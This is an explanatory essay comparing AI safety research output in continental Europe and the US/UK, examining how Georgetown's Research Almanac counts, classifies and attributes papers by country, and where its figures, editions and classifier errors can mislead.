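# Counting and comparing AI safety research from Europe and the Anglophone hubs

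## What a comparison of research output can measure

Bibliometrics measures research through publications, their citations and their authors' affiliations. Governments and universities have long used it to compare countries in fields like physics and medicine. AI safety research, broadly the study of how to make AI systems work as intended without causing harm, is a much younger field, and people began to count it this way only around 2020. These counts can be used to compare continental Europe with the United States and United Kingdom, where most dedicated AI safety organisations are based.

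People want the comparison for different reasons. Some want to direct money and effort. The team behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count of papers at three machine learning conferences, hoped to help people prioritise research. They found one American funder, Open Philanthropy, in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, against 10 for the next philanthropic funder. Policymakers have another use for the numbers, as a check on talk. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* took an estimate that safety makes up 2% of AI research and asked what it implied about public and private priorities. (The estimate came from the Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, a data project at Georgetown University.)

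Any argument that AI safety research is too concentrated in a few places also has to start from a count. In *Whose fairness?*, for example, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) studied 692 papers on bias in AI and found that 48.7% had a first author in the United States. They worry that fairness methods from a narrow set of places may not work elsewhere.

### How a paper becomes a data point

Suppose two researchers in Zurich and one in Berkeley write a paper on deception in language models. They will probably post it first on arXiv, a public repository of preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Moderators check that submissions are scholarly but don't referee them. The submission form requires a title, author names and an abstract. The arXiv guide *Title and Abstract Fields* places affiliations in parentheses after the names, but one of its two model entries has none.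 The information needed to classify the paper as Swiss or American may therefore appear only in the PDF.

Some months later the paper may come out again in the proceedings of a conference. The big ones in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which accept between 20 and 30% of submissions. Now there are two versions of one paper, and the title may have changed in between. (The team behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* couldn't retrieve 45 papers from ICML 2026 for this reason.)

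A database has to merge these versions. ETO maintains one of the largest databases, the Merged Academic Corpus, with over 280 million articles from five sources. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, two records count as the same article if they match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. One match is enough if the year or the authors' last names are also the same, and a further test matches records from the same year with nearly identical text. If the sources give different years, ETO uses the earliest, so the Zurich paper would count for the year of its preprint.

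The next factor is affiliation, the organisation an author lists on the paper. ETO tries to match the raw text to an entry in a public registry of research organisations and copies the country from that entry. OpenAlex, an open database that feeds into ETO's corpus, works in much the same way. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) explains that when OpenAlex finds no match, it looks up the raw text as a location. The author's nationality plays no part. ETO's *Documentation* for its public dashboard gives the example of a professor who moves from Texas to Tokyo. Her earlier papers still count as American, and her later ones count as Japanese. ETO gives every country on a paper credit for a whole article, which bibliometricians call full counting, so the Zurich paper would count as one article for Switzerland and one for the United States.

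Identifying a paper's country fails often enough to matter. For *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted the origins of about 2.5 million papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Neither archive's metadata gave a country, so they searched the text of the papers, starting with email addresses, then the header above the abstract, then the rest of the paper. They placed 92% of the papers. Some names were ambiguous, including Georgia (a US state or a country) and Jordan (a country or a person).

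OpenAlex also has gaps. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found no country for more than 60% of its works in each year from 2000 to 2005, though most AI safety research is more recent. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) is more relevant to Europe. It compared OpenAlex with Scopus, a commercial database, and OpenAlex's affiliation data looked less precise at the level of single institutions. The two databases may give similar comparisons between institutions, but absolute numbers are less reliable, which is a reason to trust a ranking of European universities more than a total for Europe.

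Software matches each entry in a paper's reference list to a database record and counts the match as a citation of the earlier paper. ETO adds up the citations to each article and compares the total with those of all other articles from the same year. An article at the 90th percentile has more citations than about 90% of them. Comparing within a year helps because older papers have had longer to collect citations, but it doesn't correct for the papers and metadata still missing from the databases for very recent years.

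The dataset lists the Zurich paper's title, abstract, year, organisations, countries and number of citations, but not whether its result was correct.

### Four questions that people run together

"How does Europe compare in AI safety research?" can mean several different questions, and a number useful for answering one of them often doesn't help answer the others.

| Question | Measure | What the measure needs |
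|---|---|---|
| How much does a region publish? | Number of papers, or share of the total | A rule for what counts as safety and a rule for which country gets credit |
| How much do other researchers cite it? | Citations per paper, or the top-10% rate: the share of a region's papers among the most cited tenth of their year | Reference lists, and time for citations to build up |
| How much does it produce per researcher? | Papers divided by researchers | A headcount from outside the publication data |
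| Do AI developers use it? | Uptake: use of a result in a developer's methods, tests or products | Evidence from the developers, such as technical documents and code |

Rankings by number of papers and by citations per paper can differ. On ETO's *AI safety* page, Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588 safety articles for 2019–2024 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has 452, but MIT's articles average 73.5 citations and Tsinghua's 56.5. Among the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, the United States has by far the most, with 389, but its median paper has 13 citations, fewer than in Canada (21), Austria (19), Spain (17) and the UK (14). Across countries, they found no significant correlation between volume and citations. I would not put much weight on Austria's position, since a median based on few papers can vary widely.

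Averages can also mislead. Across that whole collection, the median paper has 9 citations, but a few famous papers raise the mean to 93.5. The top-10% rate avoids this problem because a paper with 5,000 citations counts the same as any other paper above the threshold.

Much of the difference between countries in papers per author reflects team size rather than productivity. The figures from Shrestha and colleagues give 0.43 papers per author for the UK (79 papers, 183 authors), 0.41 for Germany (60 and 148), 0.34 for the United States (389 and 1,145) and 0.25 for China (60 and 241). A paper with ten British authors adds one to the UK's paper count and ten to its author count, and Shrestha and colleagues interpret the gap between the UK and China as a sign of smaller British teams. The ratio also leaves out researchers who worked on the subject but published nothing in the dataset.

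Use by developers is the hardest thing to measure from publication data. The most important developers here are the frontier laboratories, which build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers can use a method without citing it, and their researchers can cite a paper out of politeness. Counting the laboratories' own publications doesn't solve this problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers based on their titles. It acknowledges that a company blog post and an entry in an index of papers are not equivalent. Even if they were, counting them would not show whose work the laboratories rely on, only what they write about.

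Counts of joint papers come a bit closer to measuring whether research influences AI companies. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers but is the lead organisation on only 42, so its staff often work on projects that outsiders lead. At least one person at the company then knows the result, but co-authorship doesn't show whether the company uses it.

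ETO warns against using its figures alone to decide which countries are "ahead" or "behind" in a technology, because public research is only one part of the activity. The same warning applies to every publication-based measure above.

### The two groups and the place of the UK

The Anglophone hubs are the United States and the United Kingdom. Continental Europe is every other European country, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland and Norway. Canada and Australia are in neither group.

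Although the UK is in Europe, it works more like a second American hub in AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* illustrates this.

That 2026 study collected safety papers partly from a list of 35 labs and other individual authors. The list includes British organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It also includes American organisations such as Redwood Research, METR and the Center for AI Safety, and, from continental Europe, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague. A list like this depends on reputation, so it could easily miss a group in Paris or Munich that calls its work "trustworthy AI". Still, no continental country has the UK's combination of a government institute, several dedicated non-profits and the headquarters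 of Google DeepMind.

The choice changes the numbers a great deal. The bias papers again give an example, with Germany and Italy standing in for the continent. Under full counting it is wrong to add up countries' totals, because a joint paper would count twice, so the joint papers have to come off:

- Germany and Italy: 60 + 27 − 8 joint papers = 79
- United States and UK: 389 + 79 − 29 joint papers = 439
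- Germany, Italy and UK: 60 + 27 + 79 − 8 − 9 − 4 = 145, plus up to 4 papers with authors in all three countries

If the UK counts as a hub, the hubs lead Europe by 439 papers to 79, or 5.6 to 1. If it counts as part of Europe, the United States leads by 389 to between 145 and 149, or about 2.6 to 1. The lead roughly halves, and almost all of the change comes from the European side, because the UK's 79 papers are a small addition to the American total but a very large one to the German and Italian total. Adding France, the Netherlands and other European countries would reduce the effect but not reverse it.

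Published studies define Europe differently. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped the UK with Canada, Australia and New Zealand and compared them with the EU, which excludes Switzerland and Norway. Bekkerman and colleagues sorted papers by continent and put any paper with authors on more than one continent in a separate "Intercontinental" category, so a paper from London and Boston counts for neither Europe nor North America. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that 15% of the most cited safety articles have "European authors", but how to interpret that figure depends on whether it includes Oxford and Cambridge.

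### A short history of the counts

An early attempt to count AI safety papers came from the University of Zagreb in Croatia. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They covered eleven areas, from explainability and fairness to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They adjusted their search terms on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, then used the same terms in all three databases.

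They found that research activity rose sharply from 2015, with interpretability (research on how models reach their outputs) contributing most to the growth. AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. They judged value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human ones, to be the most important subject in the long run, which a count of papers could not show.

Some of their other results suggest that the searches were very broad. The journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms" were among the common keywords. These are older branches of AI that have little to do with most current worries about advanced systems. A 90% hit rate also doesn't show how many relevant papers the searches missed. The Zagreb team knew they were missing some, noting that a good deal of interesting work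 appeared only as preprints or blog posts and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California had decided not to publish most of its research. Both gaps probably exclude more work from the Anglophone hubs than from the continent, although the team's tables rank journals, techniques and topics, not countries.

Toner and Acharya, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduced regional comparison. They used groups of papers that cite one another to find 15,197 papers in eight clusters, and charted the growth of each area by region. In May 2023 ETO, which shares its data with CSET, released the Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research counts by topic, country and organisation. ETO built it to answer quick questions, such as how much European authors contribute to robotics or which companies publish the most cited safety research. It covers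 only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes an update that moved its figures to 2019 to 2024.

By 2026 researchers were using language models to sort papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used one to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model marked 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which was still to come. The study defined safety narrowly, putting fairness and general reliability in separate categories, but its 4.2% is twice the 2% that Semafor reported. The later years and the choice of three leading conferences probably explain most of the difference.

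Models can also sort papers by the type of institution they came from. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) tested three models on whether a paper came from a university, a company or both, and they were right 86 to 91% of the time. The conference count names the organisations behind safety papers but doesn't break them down by country. The Almanac remains the main public source for that breakdown.

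## What Georgetown's Research Almanac reports

ETO's *Research Almanac*, which CSET's data team last updated on 11 August 2026, puts the United States first in AI safety research for 2019 to 2024, with 11,829 articles. China follows with 6,772, Germany with 2,588 and the UK with 2,471.

ETO defines safety broadly, including robustness, explainability and bias, and ordinary computer science departments all over Germany work on those subjects. This helps explain Germany's position, which may look odd because most organisations dedicated to AI safety are American or British.

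### From five databases to one table

The Almanac uses a database called the Merged Academic Corpus, whose five sources are arXiv, the general databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the machine learning site Papers with Code, and The Lens, a commercial database that also tracks which articles patents cite. ETO collects new records every week, but the sources update on their own schedules, from daily to quarterly.

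The same paper often appears in several sources. Before comparing records, ETO's software strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, so "Trade-offs in Safe Learning" and "Tradeoffs in Safe Learning" become the same string. It also sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, because short generic entries (such as "Editorial") would otherwise produce false matches. The remaining records go through the matching tests described earlier, which ETO chose by trying different versions on pairs that people had already marked as true or false duplicates. If the software misses a match, which is more likely when records have little metadata, it counts one paper as two.

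ETO then uses a model to try to match the different names authors give for the same organisation, such as "Google", "Google UK" and "AI Team - Google Research". It doesn't combine subsidiaries with their parent companies. The Almanac's page for autonomy, a topic that covers self-driving vehicles and multi-agent systems, lists "DeepMind (Google)" as a separate UK company with 29 articles. A DeepMind paper can therefore count as British even though an American company owns the laboratory.

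Classifiers next decide which articles are about AI and which of those are about safety. The Almanac then counts the English-language ones. For each country it reports two figures besides the number of articles:

- Global share = 100 × (safety articles with at least one author in the country) ÷ (all safety articles)
- Growth = 100 × (the country's articles in 2024 − its articles in 2019) ÷ (its articles in 2019)

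The share covers all six calendar years in the window, which ETO's documentation calls a five-year period. Growth depends only on the first and last years, so an unusual figure in either can change it a lot. Articles with no recorded country count towards the field's total but not towards any country's, so they appear to lower every country's share.

### The country figures

The table below shows ETO's figures for the United States and the four largest European producers, with China, Canada and Australia included for scale. The last column shows each country's safety articles as a share of its total AI articles, which ETO gives on a separate page for the same years.

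| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Global share | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | over 2.9% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 2% | 2.9% |
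| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 2% | 2.5% |

(Australia isn't among the ten largest producers of AI research overall. It must have fewer AI articles than France, in tenth place with 40,424, and that sets a minimum for its last column.)

India, with 2,327 articles, and Japan, with 931, complete the top ten for safety. There is no row for Europe.

If 11,829 articles are 21% of the field's total, the total is about 56,300, or between 55,000 and 57,700 allowing for rounding in the percentage. The Almanac also has a table for the most cited tenth of articles. In that table, 1,643 American articles make up 30%, which implies about 5,480 articles overall, close to a tenth of the estimated total for the field.

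Germany leads the UK by only 117 articles, or 5%. ETO's safety classifier makes far too many mistakes for a gap of that size to mean anything, and the UK was ahead in the previous edition, so it's safer to treat the two countries as level. That is still striking if you think of the UK as the second centre of the field. The last column shows that German AI researchers also devote a larger share of their output to safety than British ones do (3.9% against 3.2%), at least by this definition. All four European countries have a much higher share than China, where 6,772 of almost 460,000 AI articles are about safety.

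The comparison between the Anglophone hubs and continental Europe again depends on where the UK goes. Adding the published counts gives:

- United States and UK: 11,829 + 2,471 = 14,300
- Germany, France and Italy: 2,588 + 1,159 + 1,047 = 4,794
- The same three countries with the UK: 4,794 + 2,471 = 7,265

The hubs lead by 3.0 to 1 if the UK is counted with them, and the United States leads by 1.6 to 1 if the UK is counted with Europe. Both ratios are rough because the Almanac doesn't give the number of joint papers, so those counted more than once can't be subtracted. In the worst case for the hubs, where every British paper had an American co-author and Germany, France and Italy shared no papers with each other, the hubs would still lead those three countries by 2.5 to 1 (11,829 to 4,794). Including the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the rest of the continent would lower the ratio,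 and each country could add up to 931 articles without displacing Japan from the top ten.

The American lead is also shrinking. Between 2019 and 2024, American output grew by a factor of 1.66 and German output by a factor of 2.39, so the ratio of American to German articles fell by about 31%. If both countries grew at a steady rate, the United States published around 5.6 safety articles for each German one in 2019 and 3.9 in 2024. Every European country in the table grew faster than the United States. Comparing these two years is more reliable than comparing editions of the Almanac, because ETO processed both years in the same way.

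The growth of AI research as a whole explains some of the growth in safety articles, but not most of it. Over the same years, the number of German AI articles rose by 43%, French ones by 11% and American ones by 35%. According to ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*, a page on research into attacks that make models fail, however, German output on that subject fell by 13% and American output by 9%. This work overlaps with robustness, which the safety classifier is meant to pick up, so Germany's rise in safety articles probably came mainly from other subjects. The Almanac doesn't break safety articles down by subject, so this is hard to check.

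### Universities and companies

Ten organisations have the most safety articles:

| Organisation | Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 |
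| Google | United States | 363 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 |

Text copies of this table omit the name of an American company with 363 articles, but other ETO pages make it almost certain that the company is Google. The list of companies on the autonomy page is also missing a name at the top. In its announcement of the 2019–2024 figures, ETO names the most prolific companies in autonomy as Bosch, BMW, Honda, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Baidu. The autonomy list names all of these except Google, which appears only as the parent of DeepMind, under the UK.

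The Technical University of Munich is the only European organisation in the top ten. Its 340 articles make up 13% of Germany's total, while Carnegie Mellon's 646 are only 5.5% of the American total. No British university makes the list, so Oxford and Cambridge can have no more than 326 articles each. The French research agency CNRS is also absent, although it ranks sixth in the world for AI articles in general, with 11,686. European research may be spread over more institutions than American research, but a list of ten is too short to establish that. The size of a country's leading university is a poor guide to the country's total output, since the UK has almost as many articles as Germany but no institution with as many as Munich.

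Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is the only European firm among the ten companies with the most safety articles. Its 93 articles put it eighth, behind Google (363), Microsoft (326), IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124), and ahead of Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76). No European company is in the top ten for AI as a whole, so Europe does slightly better in safety. The car industry may be the reason, since Bosch ranks third among companies in autonomy and BMW joint sixth. A supplier of braking and driver-assistance systems has obvious reasons to study whether a model will behave reliably on the road.

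OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier laboratories with large safety teams, are not on the list of companies, so neither has more than 76 articles under its own name. IBM has more than three times as many articles as either, but it is not usually thought of as a leader in research on the severe risks of advanced AI. Counting articles under a broad definition favours big companies with many conventional research groups and misses work that a laboratory publishes only on its own website.

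### Comparing the three editions

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years and starting a year later than the one before. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, published in 2025, covers 2018 to 2023.

| Years covered | All safety articles | US share | China's share | Europe's share | US articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
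| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 19% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 18% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | not published | 11,829 |

(The US counts in the first two rows are the share multiplied by the total. The total in the last row is the estimate worked out above.)

The apparent halving of America's share of AI safety research in two years is unreliable because the article counts in the last column are inconsistent between editions. The number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 when the window moved forward by a year, even though the field was growing and the new edition reports American growth of 66%.

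The editions for 2018–2023 and 2019–2024 have five years in common, so they can be compared on the same period:

- In the 2018–2023 edition, 13,500 articles over six years is an average of 2,250 a year. American output was growing, so 2018 should have been no better than average. That leaves at least 11,250 articles for 2019 to 2023.
- In the 2019–2024 edition, 11,829 articles is an average of about 1,972 a year. The year 2024 should have been at least average, which leaves at most 9,857 articles for 2019 to 2023.

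At least 1,400 American articles, or 12%, therefore disappeared from the count for the same five years. Rounding can't account for this, since the loss would still be almost 1,100 if the 2018–2023 edition had only 44,500 articles and an American share of 29.5%. The loss is probably larger, because 2018 probably had far fewer articles than an average year and 2024 far more. Assuming steady growth of 312% in the older edition (the rate for the whole field) and 66% in the newer one, the American count for 2019 to 2023 drops by a quarter, from about 12,500 to 9,300.

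American researchers can't have published fewer papers in 2019 to 2023 after the fact. ETO must have changed how it counted them.

Late data can't be the cause either. ETO warns that its figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, because its sources take time to add new papers and their metadata. But by 2026 ETO had had an extra year to collect papers from 2022 and 2023, so late additions should have raised the American count for those years.

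The corpus's change log has a much better candidate. (The Almanac has its own change log, but the last entry is from November 2023.) On 16 October 2025, ETO updated the model that matches authors to organisations, the classification of research fields and the underlying data sources. When ETO announced the 2019–2024 figures, it said that they build on these changes and mentioned "more accurate author-affiliation metadata". The date fits, and so does the type of change, since the organisation determines the country.

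The totals also suggest that the lower US count comes from changes in recorded affiliations more than from a change in the definition of safety. If growth was steady, the 2018–2023 edition had about 3,300 articles in 2018 and 13,600 in 2023. Removing the 2018 articles and adding another 13,600 for 2024 gives roughly 55,000 for 2019 to 2024, close to the new edition's total. So ETO seems to have kept about as many safety articles as expected but assigned fewer of them to the United States. China's count for 2019 to 2023 may not have fallen at all, since it was at least 4,500 in the old edition and at most about 5,640 in the new one.

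The ranking of organisations changed as well. Google had the most safety articles in the 2018–2023 edition, and every organisation in the top ten except Tsinghua was American. A year later Google was seventh, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had entered at third and the Technical University of Munich at ninth. Such large changes are hard to explain by one year of new research. Munich may have entered the top ten partly because the new model recognises more versions of its name.

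The lower American figure is more accurate if the old model credited papers to American organisations by mistake and the new one corrected this, but not if ETO's sources lost affiliations that they used to have. There is some evidence that one source, OpenAlex, did. Najko, in *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, compared OpenAlex before and after it moved to a new system, Walden, in late 2025, and found that only about 6% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had affiliations in the new version. Articles from 2025 are outside the Almanac's window, so this only shows how such a loss could happen.

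Many of the safety articles in the Almanac probably have no identified country. The ten leading countries have 31,796 safety articles, or 57% of the total, even when joint papers count more than once. At least 43% must therefore come from other countries or from nowhere that ETO could identify, compared with about 30% for AI as a whole. Safety papers are probably missing affiliations more often than other AI papers, perhaps because so many of them are preprints. It seems unlikely that safety research is so much more common outside the leading countries than other AI research is. If missing affiliations explain the gap, the American share of safety papers with a known country is well above 21%, and the German and British shares are also higher than they look. Ratios between countries should be more reliable than shares, provided that affiliations go missing at similar rates everywhere.

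The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. The log lists no change to affiliations between those two editions, and the same test shows no contradiction: 2018 to 2022 had at least 10,000 American articles on the old count and at most 11,250 on the new one. The drop could be real. Still, only 1,500 of the 15,000 articles added in the second edition were American, which is very few for a country that had 40% of the field. New papers added before their affiliation data could account for part of the drop. ETO wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones and that the difference might not be meaningful. But in its published numbers, the gap between the American and European shares narrowed by more than that, from 21 points to 12.

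Europe's latest published share is 18%, for 2018 to 2023. That works out to about 8,100 articles, compared with 13,500 for the United States. ETO doesn't define "European" in either post, so the figure may or may not include the UK.

The country counts for 2019 to 2024 suggest that "European" includes the UK, which is also the more natural reading. If Europe still had 18% of the total, it would have about 10,000 articles. Germany, the UK, France and Italy have 7,265, so three or four more countries with nearly as many articles as Japan could supply the rest, as could a larger number of countries with fewer. Without the UK, the remainder is about 5,200 articles, which would take at least six countries with as many as Japan. But if the new affiliation model removed European articles as it removed American ones, Europe's share would now be below 18% and this evidence would be much weaker.

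## Deciding which papers count as AI safety

Germany's place beside the UK in the Almanac depends on how ETO defines AI safety and how well its software applies that definition. The field has no leading journal, and the big repositories have no safety category, so ETO wrote its own definition with researchers at CSET.

### The broad definition

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. The definition stresses use because a model can pass its developers' tests and still fail later, when the data look different from its training data or someone gives it malicious inputs. In practice this leads to the following decisions:

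| Usually counts as safety | Usually doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Robustness to malicious inputs, noisy data and unfamiliar conditions | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Ways to make a system follow a specific idea of fairness or ethics | Arguments about which idea of fairness or ethics is right |
| Unwanted bias in AI systems or their data | AI tools for problems elsewhere, such as crime prevention |
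| Explainability, alignment with human values, monitoring and control | Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Testing and verification in the place of use | Research agendas, polls of researchers and bibliometrics |
| Governance, training and interface design that affect how a system performs | Indirect social effects, such as AI destabilising governments |

An article has to be mainly about one of the subjects on the left. A short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. A paper arguing that developers should prefer utilitarian ethics to duty-based ethics probably wouldn't count, but a method for making a system follow utilitarian values probably would. Developers often don't state what they intend, so ETO assumes that they don't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates therefore isn't working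 as intended, regardless of its documentation. ETO leaves out articles whose relevance is unclear.

Some of these rules have odd results. A strict reader could exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the best-known papers in the field, because it is a research agenda. Toner and Acharya describe it as an attempt to turn philosophical worries into technical problems. But the definition includes research on AI systems that work well with people, so a good deal of robotics research qualifies. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify because most of them deal with incentives for developers rather than the systems themselves. Continental Europe could therefore lose some papers on EU law, and the UK could lose papers from its AI governance institutes. It's hard to say which loss is larger.

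### How the classifier works

Nobody could read every AI article, so ETO trained software to imitate people applying the definition:

1. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. The articles came partly from AI research in general and partly from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety papers were likely to appear.
2. Other CSET researchers labelled 256 of the articles again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed for 75% of them, which leaves 64 articles in dispute.
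3. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the whole collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
4. Using the development set, ETO wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns, venues or publication years, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article.
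5. The rules then voted on the articles. In the development set, an article got 5.3 votes on average, and for about a tenth of articles the votes conflicted. A program called Snorkel Flow combined the votes into a "weak" label, which is a best guess and not a human judgment.
6. ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. This kind of model gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability that the article is about safety.
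7. Finally, ETO ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in its corpus.

Weak labels let ETO train on many thousands of articles after reading fewer than 3,000, but the model can learn the rules' mistakes. For example, if a rule made recent articles more likely to get a safety label, some of the growth in safety research shown in the Almanac would come from the rule rather than from researchers publishing more.

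On the validation set, 73.1% of the articles the model flagged were about safety (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall).

### Correcting a count for errors

Precision and recall are enough to correct a total:

- Correctly flagged articles = flagged articles × precision
- True count = correctly flagged articles ÷ recall = flagged articles × precision ÷ recall

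With ETO's figures, the correction multiplies a count by 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or 0.916. The Almanac's estimated total of 56,300 safety articles would become about 51,600. Around 15,100 of the flagged articles, more than a quarter, wouldn't belong, but the model would also have missed around 10,400 that do, so the errors would mostly cancel and the total could still be roughly right.

For a comparison of regions, the correction may not matter at all. If the model makes errors at the same rates everywhere, both counts shrink by 8.4% and the ratio between them stays the same. The full formula shows when this fails:

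True ratio = (continent's flagged articles ÷ hubs' flagged articles) × (continent's precision ÷ hubs' precision) × (hubs' recall ÷ continent's recall)

Suppose the model flags 1,000 articles from each region and recall is 79.8% in both, but precision is 80% for the hubs and 65% for the continent:

- Hubs: 1,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.798 = 1,003
- Continent: 1,000 × 0.65 ÷ 0.798 = 815

The actual ratio of continental to hub papers is 0.81, although the two regions looked level. A gap like this could arise if continental engineers wrote more papers about using AI to make cars or factories safer. Those papers use many safety terms, but under ETO's definition they are about a problem in another domain. Differences in recall could offset the gap or widen it. If recall were 85% for the hubs and 69% for the continent, for instance, the two regions would be level again.

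Classification errors could overturn some of these comparisons much more easily than others. Germany's 5% lead over the UK would disappear if precision were 73.1% for Germany and 76.6% for the UK. The hubs, however, lead Germany, France and Italy by 3.0 to 1. If every article from those three countries were correctly flagged and only half of the hubs' were, the hubs would still lead by 1.5 to 1, assuming equal recall.

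### Why the published precision may not hold for the whole corpus

ETO measured precision on a set that contained far more safety articles than AI research normally does. Its own scores show this. The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, and ETO reports 76.3% for relevant articles and 82.5% for the average of relevant and irrelevant ones. Together with the precision and recall, these numbers only work out if about 31% of the validation articles were relevant. In a set of 1,000, the model would have:

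- found 247 of 309 safety articles and missed 62
- wrongly flagged 91 of 691 other articles and rejected 600

This also makes the 75% agreement between human readers less impressive. Two people who each marked a random 31% of articles as relevant would agree 57% of the time by chance. If the articles that ETO labelled twice had the same share of relevant ones, its researchers' agreement was only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

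The model wrongly flagged 91 articles as safety research, or 13% of the irrelevant articles in the validation set. If it had the same error rate across the corpus, it would flag at least 13% of all AI research, but ETO has estimated that only about 2% is about safety. The irrelevant articles in the validation set must therefore have been unusually difficult to classify, which makes sense because ETO looked for articles that might be about safety. An ordinary paper on image compression is easier to reject than one on the reliability of medical models.

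So the error rate on ordinary articles must be much lower than 13%, but it isn't clear how much lower, and small differences matter. Imagine 100,000 AI articles of which 1,500 are about safety, and a model that finds 79.8% of these, or 1,197:

| Share of irrelevant articles wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 246 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 493 | 71% |
| 1% | 985 | 55% |

Precision also depends on how common safety research is in a country, even if the model treats every article the same way. Where safety papers are rare, there are more irrelevant articles to wrongly flag for each relevant one. I expect this to lower precision most for China, since ETO flags only 1.5% of Chinese AI articles, against 4.5% of American ones. If the model wrongly flagged 0.5% of irrelevant articles everywhere, precision would be about 89% for the United States, 88% for Germany, 85% for the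 UK and 67% for China.

This effect is small for the European comparison. Correcting for it would raise the hubs' lead over Germany, France and Italy from 3.0:1 to 3.1:1, or to 3.3:1 if the model wrongly flagged 1% of papers. Only a real difference in subject matter or vocabulary between the regions would change the ratio much more.

A direct check would take fairly little work. Someone could draw 200 flagged articles at random from each region, remove the authors' names and affiliations, and ask two people to label whether each one is about AI safety. If 80% of the articles from the hubs and 65% of those from the continent qualified, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 9 points, so the check could detect a gap of that size. With 100 articles from each region, the margin would be about 12 points.

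Recall is harder to check because it requires finding safety articles among those the model rejected. In the example above with a 0.5% error rate, only about three of every 1,000 rejected articles would be relevant, so a simple random sample would find few of them. It is better to sample more heavily from rejected articles that contain safety keywords or narrowly missed being flagged, and then weight the results to match the whole collection. Each region would still need its own sample.

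### Two narrower counts

The 2026 count of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR leaves out much of what ETO includes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the language model used for the count, classified each of the 55,794 papers as safety (misalignment and other risks of frontier systems), truthfulness and reliability (including explainability), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subjects and used a seven-point scale to score how central safety was to each paper.

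Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), where researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team published its instructions to the model and the model's reason for each decision, so other people can check the decisions on individual papers.

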